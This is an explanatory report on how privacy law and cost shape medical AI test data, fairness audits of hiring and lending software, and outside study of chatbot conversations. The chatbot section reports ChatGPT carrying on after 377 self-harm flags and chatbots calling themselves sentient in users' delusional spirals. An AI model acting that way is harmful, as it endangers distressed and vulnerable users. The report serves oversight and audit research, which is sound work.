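*The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) examined six public test sets of health questions that ordinary people might ask an AI system. The 18,707 questions came from search engines, online forums, simulated conversations and fitness tracker data. Only 110 (0.6 percent) contained text copied from a medical record, such as a discharge summary. If a model answered 85 percent of those correctly, the margin of error would be almost 7 percentage points either way. Malaria came up in 39 questions and tuberculosis in 25,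 though the two diseases kill more than 1.8 million people a year.

Children appeared in 6.4 percent of the questions and people over 65 in 4.6 percent. The gap for older people is probably smaller than it looks, because a question counted only if it gave some sign of the person's age. A 70-year-old who asked about a sore knee without mentioning their age would have been counted as a standard adult. Rajkomar and colleagues, who work at Apple, argue that these test sets cannot show whether models do worse on the missing topics. They do not claim that models do.

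Medical imaging data also comes mostly from a few countries. According to *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025), 70 percent of the tasks in competitions for image-reading AI used data from the United States, 16 percent from China and 1 percent from Africa. Some tasks combined data from several countries. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 8,532 registered studies of medical AI and finds that 81 percent of those with a known location were in Western Europe, North America or East Asia.

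Datasets also differ in which patients they include and how well they describe them. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares four large collections of chest X-rays. Most patients were between 40 and 65 in two American collections and over 65 in the Spanish one. The fourth, MIMIC-CXR, does not include age or sex, although researchers can look up both for many of its patients in MIMIC-IV. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) estimates that the two darkest of six skin types make up 5.8 percent of the images in public dermatology datasets, against 31.2 percent in a worldwide comparison group. Almost none of the images had a recorded skin type, so the 5.8 percent is based largely on a model's estimates.

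#### How much of this is due to privacy rules

Privacy rules could well explain why so few test questions contain real medical records. Doctors' notes are full of names and places, removing them takes work, and any that are missed are most exposed in a test set that anyone can download. Patients are allowed to share their own records, but few will post a discharge summary online.

Privacy rules do not explain the shortage of questions about malaria, since any doctor could write some without looking at a patient's chart. They also do not explain the shortage of questions about people in crisis. Of 73 questions that involved suicidal thoughts, 62 came from forum posts and only 9 from the newer test sets of simulated conversations and tracker data, although the people who wrote the simulated conversations could have included as many such cases as they wanted.

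The gaps are also not where privacy law is strictest. The HIPAA Privacy Rule has applied in the United States since 2003, yet most of the competition tasks used American data. Europe has the GDPR, and its share of the competition data is about eight times its share of the world's population. Africa's share of the data is about a tenth of its share of the population. Rich countries have more scanners, digital records and research funding, which evidently affect where medical data comes from more than the law does. The comparison cannot show whether American hospitals would have shared even more data without HIPAA.

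The HIPAA safe harbor method does not require American hospitals to remove skin type, sex, or age up to 89, because none of these is among its 18 identifiers. Where the skin datasets lack skin type, the most likely reason is that nobody recorded it.

Cost and commercial reluctance are harder to tell apart from privacy, because a hospital can cite privacy whatever its real reason for refusing a request. De-identified data offer a partial test, because the rule does not cover them. If a hospital refuses to share them or charges a high price, HIPAA is not the reason. The hospital may want to sell the data, build its own product or avoid bad publicity. The rule causes only part of the cost of preparing data. It creates the expense of removing names from X-rays, but paying radiologists to label the images would be necessary under any law.

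The size of medical AI trials gives another rough check. In the register of 8,532 studies, 35 percent planned to enrol fewer than 100 people. If a trial of 100 patients finds no serious harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3 percent. In the experiments, authorization forms typically reduced enrolment by three in ten. Without that loss, a trial that ended with 100 people would have had about 143, and could have ruled out a rate of harm above about 2 percent. Most of these trials would still be too small to rule out lower rates.

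## How to test AI systems for unfairness when sensitive data are restricted

A company can count its AI system's mistakes without knowing anyone's ethnicity, but it needs that information to tell whether the mistakes fall more heavily on one ethnic group. Suppose an employer uses software to screen job applicants, and recruiters later read every application to find out who was qualified. The employer can then calculate the false-negative rate, which is the share of qualified applicants whom the software rejected.

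A gap between ethnic groups can remain after an employer removes ethnicity from the software's inputs, because names, schools and home addresses carry some of the same information. The employer then has no record of applicants' ethnicity to check for a gap, so an auditor has to ask applicants for their ethnicity or guess it.

### What European law allows

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of special category data unless an exception applies. These data include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age, so an employer can compare men with women under the GDPR's ordinary rules. For ethnicity, a company's main options are to get explicit consent or to rely on a law that permits the use for reasons of substantial public interest. Consent must be freely given, and *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad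 et al., 2026) notes the argument that job seekers may be unable to give it freely to an employer with so much power over them.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 was meant to supply the other exception. It classes hiring and credit-scoring software as high-risk. *Article 10* requires the companies that supply such systems, called providers, to look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination and take measures against them. Article 10(5) would have let them use special category data for this. On 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced Article 10(5) with a wider permission, Article 4a.

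Article 4a covers every AI system and model, and it covers deployers, the organisations that use a system, as well as providers. The use of sensitive data must be "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. Outside the high-risk providers' existing duties, the bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A company then has to meet six conditions, on top of the rest of the GDPR:

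1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. The company limits reuse of the data by technical means and protects them with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
3. Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data, and the company controls and documents their access.
4. No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
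5. The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
6. The company's records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

The requirement to show that other data would not work resembles the HIPAA criterion that a study could not practicably be done without identifiable records. Its effect will depend largely on how cautiously company lawyers read it. The ban on access by other parties creates a harder problem, because independent auditors are ordinarily other parties. An auditor working under contract on the company's behalf might be treated differently, but Article 4a leaves this unclear. University researchers who neither supply nor use the system cannot rely on the article, so they still need consent or one of the GDPR's exceptions for research. Because companies must delete the data, a company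 that repeats its test a year later may have to collect the data again.

Europe's data protection authorities had objected to a looser draft. In January 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported the wider permission in principle. But they asked lawmakers to confine it to cases where the risk from bias was "sufficiently serious" (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). According to Matheson's *EDPB-EDPS publishes opinion on AI Digital Omnibus proposal*, a law firm's summary, they feared abuse and wanted the draft's "necessary and proportionate" changed back to "strictly necessary". They also asked for examples of ordinary systems that would justify using such data.

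Lawmakers gave the authorities a stricter test of need by restoring "strictly necessary", with the example of software that scores people's applications for public permits or licences. They did not adopt "sufficiently serious", so a bias likely to harm fundamental rights is enough, with no explicit minimum for the size of the harm.

Companies are therefore allowed to use sensitive data to test for bias well before most of them are required to test. The duties for high-risk hiring and credit software start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028. Article 4a creates no duty to test systems that are not high-risk.

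### Why American lenders ask some borrowers about race and not others

American law restricts the same data for a different reason, which is to prevent discrimination. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, on the theory that lenders cannot misuse information they don't have. A bank that offers car loans and credit cards therefore usually has no record of its customers' race.

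The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's current *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* contains an exception that lets a lender ask applicants for sensitive data in a "self-test" of its own compliance. The Federal Reserve Board created this exception in 2003, when it reviewed the ban on asking for such data and kept it. The lender must tell applicants that they need not answer, that it is asking to monitor its compliance, and that it may not discriminate based on their answer or refusal to answer.

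Mortgage lenders, by contrast, must ask applicants for their ethnicity, race and sex. If an applicant declines to answer, the lender must record what it can from the applicant's appearance or surname, according to the CFPB. These data have let outsiders test mortgage lenders in a way that they cannot test car lenders. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, combined mortgage records with other data and estimated that Black and Latino borrowers paid over $450 million a year more in interest than other borrowers of equal risk.

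Loans to small businesses fall between the two. Congress told lenders in 2010 to collect the owners' race, ethnicity and sex, but the CFPB narrowed its rule for doing so in April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's CFPB Cuts Small Business Lending Data Collection* (2026) reports that fewer lenders will have to collect the data. Collection starts on 1 January 2028, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Narrower Version of Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*. The CFPB dropped the detailed subcategories of race and ethnicity, the price of the loan and the reasons for refusing one. Without prices and reasons, a researcher could find that one group gets fewer loans but would struggle to find out why. The rule still generally keeps the answers away from employees who make credit decisions, according to Moore & Van Allen's *CFPB Scales Back the Small Business Credit Data Collection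 Rule*. This lets a lender collect the data for testing without letting its loan officers use them.

The CFPB also removed disparate impact from Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Disparate impact is the legal theory that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended them. A fairness audit that compares error rates measures such effects, so the change affects what an audit can lead to. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau's supervisors had already stopped using the theory and were looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Courts may not accept the bureau's new reading of the statute.

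Federal agencies face their own restrictions on data. *The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff* (King, Ho and colleagues, 2023) describes these restrictions as a large, nearly fifty-year experiment in collecting as little data as possible. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits the sharing of personal records between agencies. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency generally needs approval from the White House budget office before it puts the same questions to ten or more people. In 2021, President Biden ordered agencies to assess whether their programmes served racial groups equally, and many found they lacked the data to do so. President Trump revoked the order in 2025.

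### How many people an audit needs

Suppose the hiring software rejects 20 percent of qualified applicants in one group and 25 percent in another. An auditor who wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap, at the usual 5 percent significance level, needs about this many qualified applicants in each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.25 − 0.20)² ≈ 1,090

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. The square of the gap is in the denominator, so detecting a small gap takes a large sample. Detecting a gap between rates of 20 and 30 percent would take only about 290 qualified applicants per group.

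If the smaller group makes up a tenth of applicants, and a tenth of the applicants in each group are qualified, then qualified members of the smaller group make up 1 percent of the records. The auditor needs 109,000 records to find 1,090 of them. If the auditor has to ask applicants for their ethnicity and 40 percent agree, the auditor must ask 272,500 people.

The auditor can reduce the number of people to ask in two ways. The first is to use all the qualified applicants in the larger group, which has nine times as many, to make that group's error rate more precise. If the smaller group is the one with the 25 percent error rate, about 645 of its qualified members are then enough, which takes 64,500 records, or about 161,000 people asked. The second is to write only to qualified applicants, if recruiters have already identified them. The false-negative rate depends only on these applicants,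 so the auditor would need to write to a tenth as many people.

Some audits would need more patients than a single hospital has, even if its data were perfect. The hospital in the blood-thinner example has about ten minority patients who bled among its 5,000 charts. Detecting a five-point gap in how often a model misses bleeding would take 1,090 such patients, and finding them would take 545,000 charts.

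### How unequal consent can hide a gap

Getting enough answers does not make the comparison correct. Rejected applicants may be less willing than successful ones to do the company a favour, so the software's mistakes could be more common among people who do not answer. Suppose the software wrongly rejects 20 percent of the qualified applicants who consent and 30 percent of those who do not, in both groups. In group A 80 percent consent, and in group B 40 percent do:

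| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent rate | 80% | 40% | |
| Error rate among consenters | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| Error rate among everyone else | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| True error rate | 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 30 = 22% | 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 30 = 26% | 4 points |

The audit would find no gap, although the software treats group B worse. By the formula for consent bias, the estimate is 2 points too low for group A and 6 points too low for group B, so the audit misses a gap of 4 points. If both groups had consented at the same rate, the errors would have cancelled. Unequal consent rates can therefore distort a fairness audit more than a low rate shared by both groups.

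The company can look for signs of this bias without knowing ethnicity, because it can still count mistakes. With 1,000 qualified applicants in each group, it would see an error rate of 20 percent among the 1,200 who consented and 30 percent among the 800 who did not. That difference is a warning that the consenters are not typical, though it does not give the size of the gap between the groups. Suppose the company also knew from an outside source that 200 of the 800 belonged to group A and 600 to group B. The 240 mistakes among them could still be divided in many ways. At one extreme, all 240 fall on group B, and its overall error rate is 16 points higher than group A's. At the other, the software wrongly rejected all 200 from group A, and group A's overall error rate is 24 points higher. To narrow that range, the company would need to make an assumption about the people who did not consent,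 such as the one in the table, or learn the ethnicity of a sample of them.

### Ways round the missing data

#### Guessing ethnicity from names and addresses

American regulators and researchers often infer race from a person's surname and neighbourhood. The usual method starts with the share of people with a surname who belong to each group, from the census, and updates it with where the person lives. Suppose 60 percent of people with a certain surname belong to group A and 40 percent to group B, and the person's neighbourhood contains 2 percent of all members of group A but only 0.5 percent of group B. The probability that the person belongs to group A is

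(0.6 × 0.02) / (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.005) ≈ 0.86

The Internal Revenue Service does not ask taxpayers their race, so *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2023) used a version of this method to estimate that Black taxpayers faced audits at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Proxies can thus reveal a large disparity, but they add uncertainty, which the width of the range reflects.

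Wrong guesses about group membership usually make a gap in error rates look smaller. Suppose the true error rates are 25 percent for group A and 20 percent for group B. If 70 percent of the people labelled A actually belong to A, and 95 percent of those labelled B belong to B, the measured rates are 23.5 and 20.25 percent. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 3.25, and the auditor would need about 2.4 times as many people to detect it.

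That calculation assumes that the people with wrong labels are otherwise typical of their group. If they are not, the method can exaggerate a gap. Suppose half of group A live in neighbourhoods where nearly everyone belongs to A. The software wrongly rejects 30 percent of them and 20 percent of everyone else. The true rate for group A is 25 percent, 5 points above group B. An auditor whose method identifies only the people in those neighbourhoods as members of A would measure a 10-point gap.

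In Europe, guessing sensitive data does not avoid the law either. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that Article 9 also protects data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly, in a case where publishing a partner's name could disclose someone's sexual orientation. An ethnicity guessed from a surname is therefore probably special category data too. Guessing race from photographs may also breach the AI Act, which prohibits systems that sort individuals by biometric data to deduce their race (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), although labelling a lawfully acquired set of images is exempt.

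#### Voluntary surveys and made-up applicants

An employer can ask applicants to state their ethnicity on a separate, optional form. Their answers are more accurate than an algorithm's guesses, but the employer gets them only from applicants who respond. This method is the most exposed to the bias in the table above.

An auditor can also test the software without real applicants or data on anyone's ethnicity, by sending it identical applications under different names. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, gave language models more than 500 real CVs with the names changed, and the models favoured names associated with white people in 85 percent of cases. Such tests are good at detecting whether a name changes the outcome, but they cannot detect a gap that arises because real applicants from different groups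 have different schools, career breaks or ways of describing their work.

#### Trusted third parties and encrypted shares

Applicants may be more willing to disclose their ethnicity to an independent body than to the employer. In the simplest arrangement, the employer sends the body a list of its decisions, applicants send it their ethnicity, and it publishes only the error rate for each group. But the body then holds a file of names, ethnicities and job applications, which someone could steal or a court could demand. The ban on access by other parties in Article 4a also prevents a company from handing over ethnicity data it already holds, so the body would have to collect the data itself, normally with consent.

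Multi-party computation removes the need for any one organisation to keep that file. It splits each sensitive value into two numbers that are meaningless separately. In the scheme that He and colleagues describe, the value *x* is combined with a random number *r*. One party gets *x* + *r*, the other gets *x* − *r*, and the average of the two is *x*. Here *x* is 1 for an applicant who belongs to the group and 0 for one who does not:

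| Applicant | *x* | *r* | Employer's share | Third party's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 37 | 38 | −36 |
| Second | 0 | −12 | −12 | 12 |
| Third | 1 | 5 | 6 | −4 |
| Total | 2 | | 32 | −28 |

Each party adds up its own column, and they combine only the totals, which gives (32 − 28) / 2 = 2 members of the group. Repeating this for only the wrongly rejected applicants gives the number of mistakes in the group, and dividing that by the group's size gives the error rate. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps round at a fixed number, like a clock, so that a very large or small share gives no hint about *x*.

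This scheme still requires some trust in the third party, which receives the applicant's answer and generates the random number, and so could keep both. Splitting the value on the applicant's own device would avoid this. The two parties must also not pool their shares or publish results for very small groups, since the error rate for a group with one member reveals what happened to that person.

The arithmetic adds no noise, so the result is as accurate as the answers allow, but it doesn't correct for people who never answer. He and colleagues mention the Boston Women's Workforce Council, which uses the technique to measure pay gaps by sex and race across employers. Those employers could already have their workers' details on file, so the council needed only a safe way to combine the data. Auditors checking European hiring for ethnic bias usually have to find a way to collect the data first.

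Another technique, differential privacy, adds random noise to published totals so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in them. A smaller value of a parameter called ε gives more privacy and more noise. For a simple count, the noise typically moves the total by about 1.4/ε people. At ε = 0.5 that is about 3 people, which hardly matters among 1,090 qualified applicants but shifts the error rate of a group of 50 by almost 6 points. At ε = 0.05 it is about 28 people, enough to make the result for 50 applicants useless. In tests cited by He and colleagues, fairness measures were reliable with 1,000 people at the higher ε but needed more than 5,000 at the lower. The loss of accuracy is therefore worst for the smallest minorities.

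| Method | Who learns an individual's ethnicity | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing from name and address | Nobody for certain, but the auditor holds a guess | Wrong labels shrink or exaggerate the gap |
| Voluntary survey | The employer or its survey team | Consent may differ between groups |
| Made-up applicants | Nobody | Misses gaps that come from real differences in applications |
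| Trusted third party | The third party | Depends on consent, and one organisation holds everything |
| Encrypted shares | Nobody, if the parties follow the rules | Depends on consent |
| Noise added to totals | Whoever holds the original data | Small groups become unmeasurable |

### Whether job seekers would share their data

He and colleagues asked 833 job seekers in European countries covered by the GDPR how they felt about different versions of the encrypted scheme, and analysed 795 of the responses. Participants first had to answer three questions correctly to show that they understood it. They rated each feature from −3 to +3, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100, on which 50 is neutral:

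| Feature | Lower-rated option | Higher-rated option |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | None: 40 | $5 gift card: 80 |
| Protection | Anonymised and encrypted: 76 | Also split between parties: 86 |
| Where the data are stored | Specialised company: 57 | Research centre: 77 |
| Who runs the audit | Company that develops the hiring software: 64 | Auditors and regulators: 74 |
| Data collected | Demographic data only: 67 | Also qualifications and hiring decisions: 75 |
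| Use | Testing the software: 72 | Testing and developing it: 79 |

Splitting the data raised the score by 10 points, so the technique seems to reassure people as well as protect them. Participants also preferred schemes that collected more data and used them for more purposes. He and colleagues suggest that people thought a fuller dataset would do more for fairness. If they are right, an auditor who asks for as little data as possible may not recruit the most participants, although the GDPR generally requires companies to collect no more than they need.

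Participants ranked privacy protection first among the features and payment last, but when they chose between complete schemes, payment had the most influence, at 24 percent of the total, compared with 15 percent for privacy protection. Payment could raise consent rates, but He and colleagues warn that it might also undermine the claim that people consented freely.

These scores measure how acceptable participants found a scheme, not how many would take part. The 40 for an unpaid scheme means that the average participant found it slightly unacceptable. Nobody in the study handed over data for an audit. The participants had signed up to a website that pays people to answer questions, so they were probably more open to sharing than most job seekers. The Australian vaccination study, in which only 21 percent of mothers returned an opt-in form, is a better guide to how many people act on a request.

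The study gives some evidence about which groups would be missing. Non-white participants were more willing than white ones to accept the basic level of protection (80 against 74) and to let the company that develops the software run the audit (67 against 61). The larger group therefore seemed more likely to hold back, contrary to the usual worry about minorities, and a difference in either direction can distort the measured gap. But He and colleagues recruited 300 of the non-white participants separately, and people who join a paid panel may differ from others in their group, so an auditor should measure consent in each group instead of assuming it.

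### Whether the law is what stops companies testing

Companies that do not test for gaps between ethnic groups often blame data protection law, but the real reason may be cost or fear of lawsuits. The stated reason may also differ from the real one when hospitals refuse requests for data.

For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2021), Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 people who worked on or near algorithmic fairness. They described legal obstacles to using sensitive data, but also worries about public reaction and doubts about whether the data would be reliable. The interviews have the same weakness as Ness's survey of epidemiologists, since people who want data are reporting on the rules that keep it from them. In Britain, the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation found in its 2020 review of algorithmic bias that some organisations were reluctant to collect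 such data because they thought data protection law prevented it. British law already had an exception for monitoring equality of opportunity, so at least part of the obstacle was institutional over-caution, like that of hospitals after 2003.

American lenders are the clearest case of a legal ban, but the ban has an exception. Since 2003, the self-test exception has let lenders ask car-loan applicants about race to test their own lending. The ban therefore doesn't explain why a lender has not run such a test, and liability is a plausible reason. In 2013 the car lender Ally agreed to pay $98 million after federal agencies, using guesses about borrowers' race and ethnicity from names and addresses, accused it of charging minority borrowers more. A company that tests its own loans may create the evidence for such a case. Steptoe's *CFPB Substantially Scales Back Section 1071 Small Business Lending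 Rule*, a law firm's analysis, describes exposure to fair-lending claims as a central concern for lenders that had to report prices and reasons for refusal. That concern is about lenders' legal risk rather than applicants' privacy.

New York City removed much of the legal uncertainty, but few tests were published. Since July 2023, employers there that use automated hiring tools have had to publish a yearly audit comparing results by sex and race. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. The other 373 were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that largely determine a hiring decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. Some may also have tested in private. But many American employers already invite applicants to state their race, so a lack of permission to ask is unlikely to be the main reason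 so few published audits.

Testing can be expensive even without privacy rules. If recruiters spent five minutes on each of the 109,000 applications in the earlier example, they would need about 9,100 hours, or more than four years of one person's work. Giving every applicant a $5 gift card for supplying their ethnicity would cost $545,000. A large employer could afford both, but a small one, which would have far fewer applicants, could not afford testing on this scale.

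Federal agencies provide somewhat better evidence that law matters. The president had ordered them to look for disparities, and they had no profits to protect, yet many still lacked the data. King and colleagues traced specific obstacles to the Privacy Act and the Paperwork Reduction Act. But agencies can also be sued or embarrassed, and the tax study shows that a determined team could produce a useful estimate without a change to either law.

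The 2026 changes in the United States will be hard to interpret. By dropping disparate impact, the CFPB reduced the risk that a lender's own test will be used against it, which should encourage testing, but it also reduced the risk of having an undetected gap, which was a main reason to test. If lenders now test less, that would not show that they never feared lawsuits.

Europe offers a cleaner comparison, because Article 9 of the GDPR restricts data on ethnicity but not sex. If the GDPR was the main obstacle, companies should have tested for sex gaps much more often than ethnic gaps before July 2026, and the difference should shrink now that Article 4a applies. If cost or fear of lawsuits was the main obstacle, both kinds of test should have been rare, and Article 4a should change little. The comparison is imperfect, since employers often have applicants' sex on file but would have to collect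 their ethnicity. The best time to make the comparison is before December 2027, when the duties for high-risk AI systems begin and companies will have a second reason to test.

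## How to study real chatbot conversations under privacy rules

Auditors of hiring software usually have to collect their own data, but the data needed to study what chatbots do to their users already exist, because every message passes through a company's computers. The company's own safety staff can read some of these messages, but outside researchers, such as academics, evaluation groups and regulators, mostly cannot.

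### What conversations reveal that prepared tests do not

A prepared test shows how a model answers questions that a researcher thought of, usually one at a time. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI after finding months of ChatGPT conversations on his phone. According to their complaint, OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but the conversations continued. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges, a problem that single-question tests would not have detected.

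Delusions also develop over long conversations. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore and colleagues (2026) obtained 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The chatbot presented itself as sentient in about a fifth of its messages. Many of the 19 came from a support group, so the study shows how such conversations go but not how common they are.

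Only the company that runs a chatbot can work out how often its users show signs of mental distress or emotional attachment. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that the same share showed heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and that 0.07 percent, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These groups may overlap.

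OpenAI warned that such rare events are hard to measure. For example, suppose software checks a million users, of whom 1,500 are at risk. It catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It will flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 wrongly, so only about 12 percent of those flagged are at risk. Someone has to read a sample of the conversations to find out how many flags are correct.

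Misuse may be visible only across many conversations. One request for a polite email from a bank looks harmless, but 400 such requests from the same account look suspicious. Harm to children is even harder to find because the logs may not show which users are children. According to Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), Anthropic bars people under 18 from opening accounts but does not require proof of age.

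### What the companies keep

Jennifer King's team at Stanford read 28 privacy policies and related documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies trained their models on consumers' chats by default, and only some let users opt out. Some kept chats indefinitely, and some allowed staff or contractors to read them. King's team found that the policies left out essential information, and a policy is only a company's account of what it does.

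Training on chats and monitoring them for safety are separate uses, with separate time limits. A user who opts out of training does not opt out of monitoring. The terms that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2025 show the range:

| Arrangement | How long the company keeps the chats | What a safety team can study |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic consumer who allows training | Up to 5 years | Changes over months or years |
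| Anthropic consumer who refuses training | 30 days | Recent conversations |
| Anthropic chats flagged for breaking the rules | Up to 2 years | Known cases of misuse |
| OpenAI business customer, standard terms | Up to 30 days | Recent abuse |
| Business customer with a zero-retention agreement | Not kept after the reply | Only what automatic filters catch at the time |

The 30-day limit works better for detecting fraud than for studying emotional dependence, which may take half a year to develop. The five-year file covers a long enough period, but only for users who allowed training. If people who confide in a chatbot are more likely to refuse, the longest records will underrepresent them. Some companies also remove personal details before training, which protects users. But if this removes the link to the account, researchers can no longer follow one person over time.

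Zero-retention agreements leave the largest gap in the conversations available for study. Hospitals, banks and law firms have good reason to want them because a chat that isn't stored can't leak. But a firm that builds a companion app on another company's model might have one too. The model's developer then couldn't review a conversation that went wrong, and the only full record, if one existed, would belong to the app's owner.

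### How outsiders get conversations

#### Datasets that users donate

The best-known public collections date from 2023 and 2024. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models, recorded by researchers on a website where people tried out and compared chatbots. WildChat offered free use of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to let researchers record and publish their chats, and collected about a million conversations from roughly 200,000 people. An expanded version from 2025 has 4.8 million, but the fully public part leaves out conversations that software flagged as toxic.

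WildChat's users knew that researchers were recording them, and many came for the free access. More than a tenth of the user messages in the original WildChat were toxic by automatic measures. People did not have to log in, which may have attracted some who wanted to do things they would not try on their own account. Someone in despair at night was probably talking to an ordinary chatbot on a phone instead. WildChat may therefore contain a larger share of abuse and a smaller share of distress than ordinary chatbot use does.

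If WildChat's users had resembled ChatGPT's, about 300 of the 200,000 would have shown signs of suicidal planning in any one week. If such people were a tenth as likely as others to use a service that records conversations, only about 30 would appear, and the measured rate would be a tenth of the true one. Quadrupling the dataset would not correct this error, as Meng explains in work on large biased samples.

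Donated chats can also expose the donors. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted, was withdrawn because it contained social security numbers and other personal details.

#### Copies that users request

Under the GDPR, people can demand a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and ChatGPT has an export button that does much the same. They can then give the copy to a researcher. This produces the fullest record of any one person, because it covers months of ordinary use before they knew anyone would study it.

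This method also yields very few participants. Each one has to request the file, wait for it and hand over the most private parts along with the rest. Most mothers in the Australian vaccination study did not return a form that asked for much less. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) reviewed the settings of six services in late 2024 for *Privacy Control in Conversational LLM Platforms* and found that what a user can see, delete or share differs from one chatbot to another. Differences between two companies' exports may therefore come from their settings, and neither export includes chats the user deleted.

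#### Summaries that a model writes

Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in December 2024, lets staff study conversations without reading them. A model notes the topic and other features of each conversation. Software groups similar conversations, and a model writes a title and description for each group, with instructions to leave out private details. Clio then discards groups with too few users, and another model checks the rest for anything that could identify someone. In a test on invented conversations whose topics Anthropic knew, Clio recovered the mix of topics with about 94 percent accuracy. Anthropic also used Clio on real conversations and found a network of accounts using Claude to write spam for search engines.

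Clio avoids the bias of donated chats because it doesn't rely on volunteers. Anthropic used the same approach to study about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. It reported in January 2026 that about 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, a figure that donated chats could not have produced.

The minimum group size hides the rarest harms. Suppose Clio runs on a million conversations and drops any group with fewer than 50. A harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations will appear about ten times, so it will be missing from the results. The model may also make systematic errors in judging conversations, which an outsider who sees only the descriptions cannot find. Outsiders did find an error in 2021 in a large dataset that Facebook had given academics on how people used the site. The dataset omitted about half of Facebook's American users.

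#### Work inside the company

A company can instead let outsiders use the full data to study their own questions, much as health researchers do in secure environments. For a study of the 2020 US election, Meta worked with 17 academics who had the final say over what the papers claimed, but only Meta's staff handled the raw data. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, concluded in 2023 that the academics had "independence by permission", because they could ask only about data they knew existed.

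OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab came closest to doing this for a chatbot. In their March 2025 study, software classified nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions without people reading them, and 981 adults agreed to use ChatGPT for four weeks while researchers followed them. The people who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. The researchers assigned the kind of conversation at random but let participants decide how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. A study like this also depends on the company's willingness to do it.

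#### Data that the law makes companies share

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires some companies to share data with researchers. It covers online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can request public data from them. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also demand internal data if they need it to study risks to society, such as harm to mental health or to children.

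Article 40 covers chatbots that are part of a designated service, such as Grok on X or Meta AI on Instagram. It covers a stand-alone chatbot only if the Commission designates it. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold for designation. At the start of 2026, the Commission was still considering whether to designate it and had not designated any stand-alone chatbot.

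A company can ask the regulator to change a request only if it does not have the data or if sharing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, such as trade secrets. The researchers must show that they can protect personal data, and the regulator decides whether they can. A company worried about privacy therefore has to argue for better safeguards, because it cannot refuse on that ground.

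California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, does not give auditors access to conversations. Companies must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Starting in July 2027, they must also report to the state each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, without including any personal information. An earlier version of the bill would also have made them report how often the chatbot itself raised the subject of suicide. The number of referrals is hard to interpret alone, because a high number could mean that many users were in distress or that the filter flags too many conversations.

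| Route | Whose conversations | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Donated datasets | People who accept recording, often for free access | Little intimate use |
| Copies that users request | A few highly motivated users | Severe cases or enthusiasts, minus deleted chats |
| Automated summaries | Nearly all consumers of one company | Rare harms vanish, and the model's errors stay hidden |
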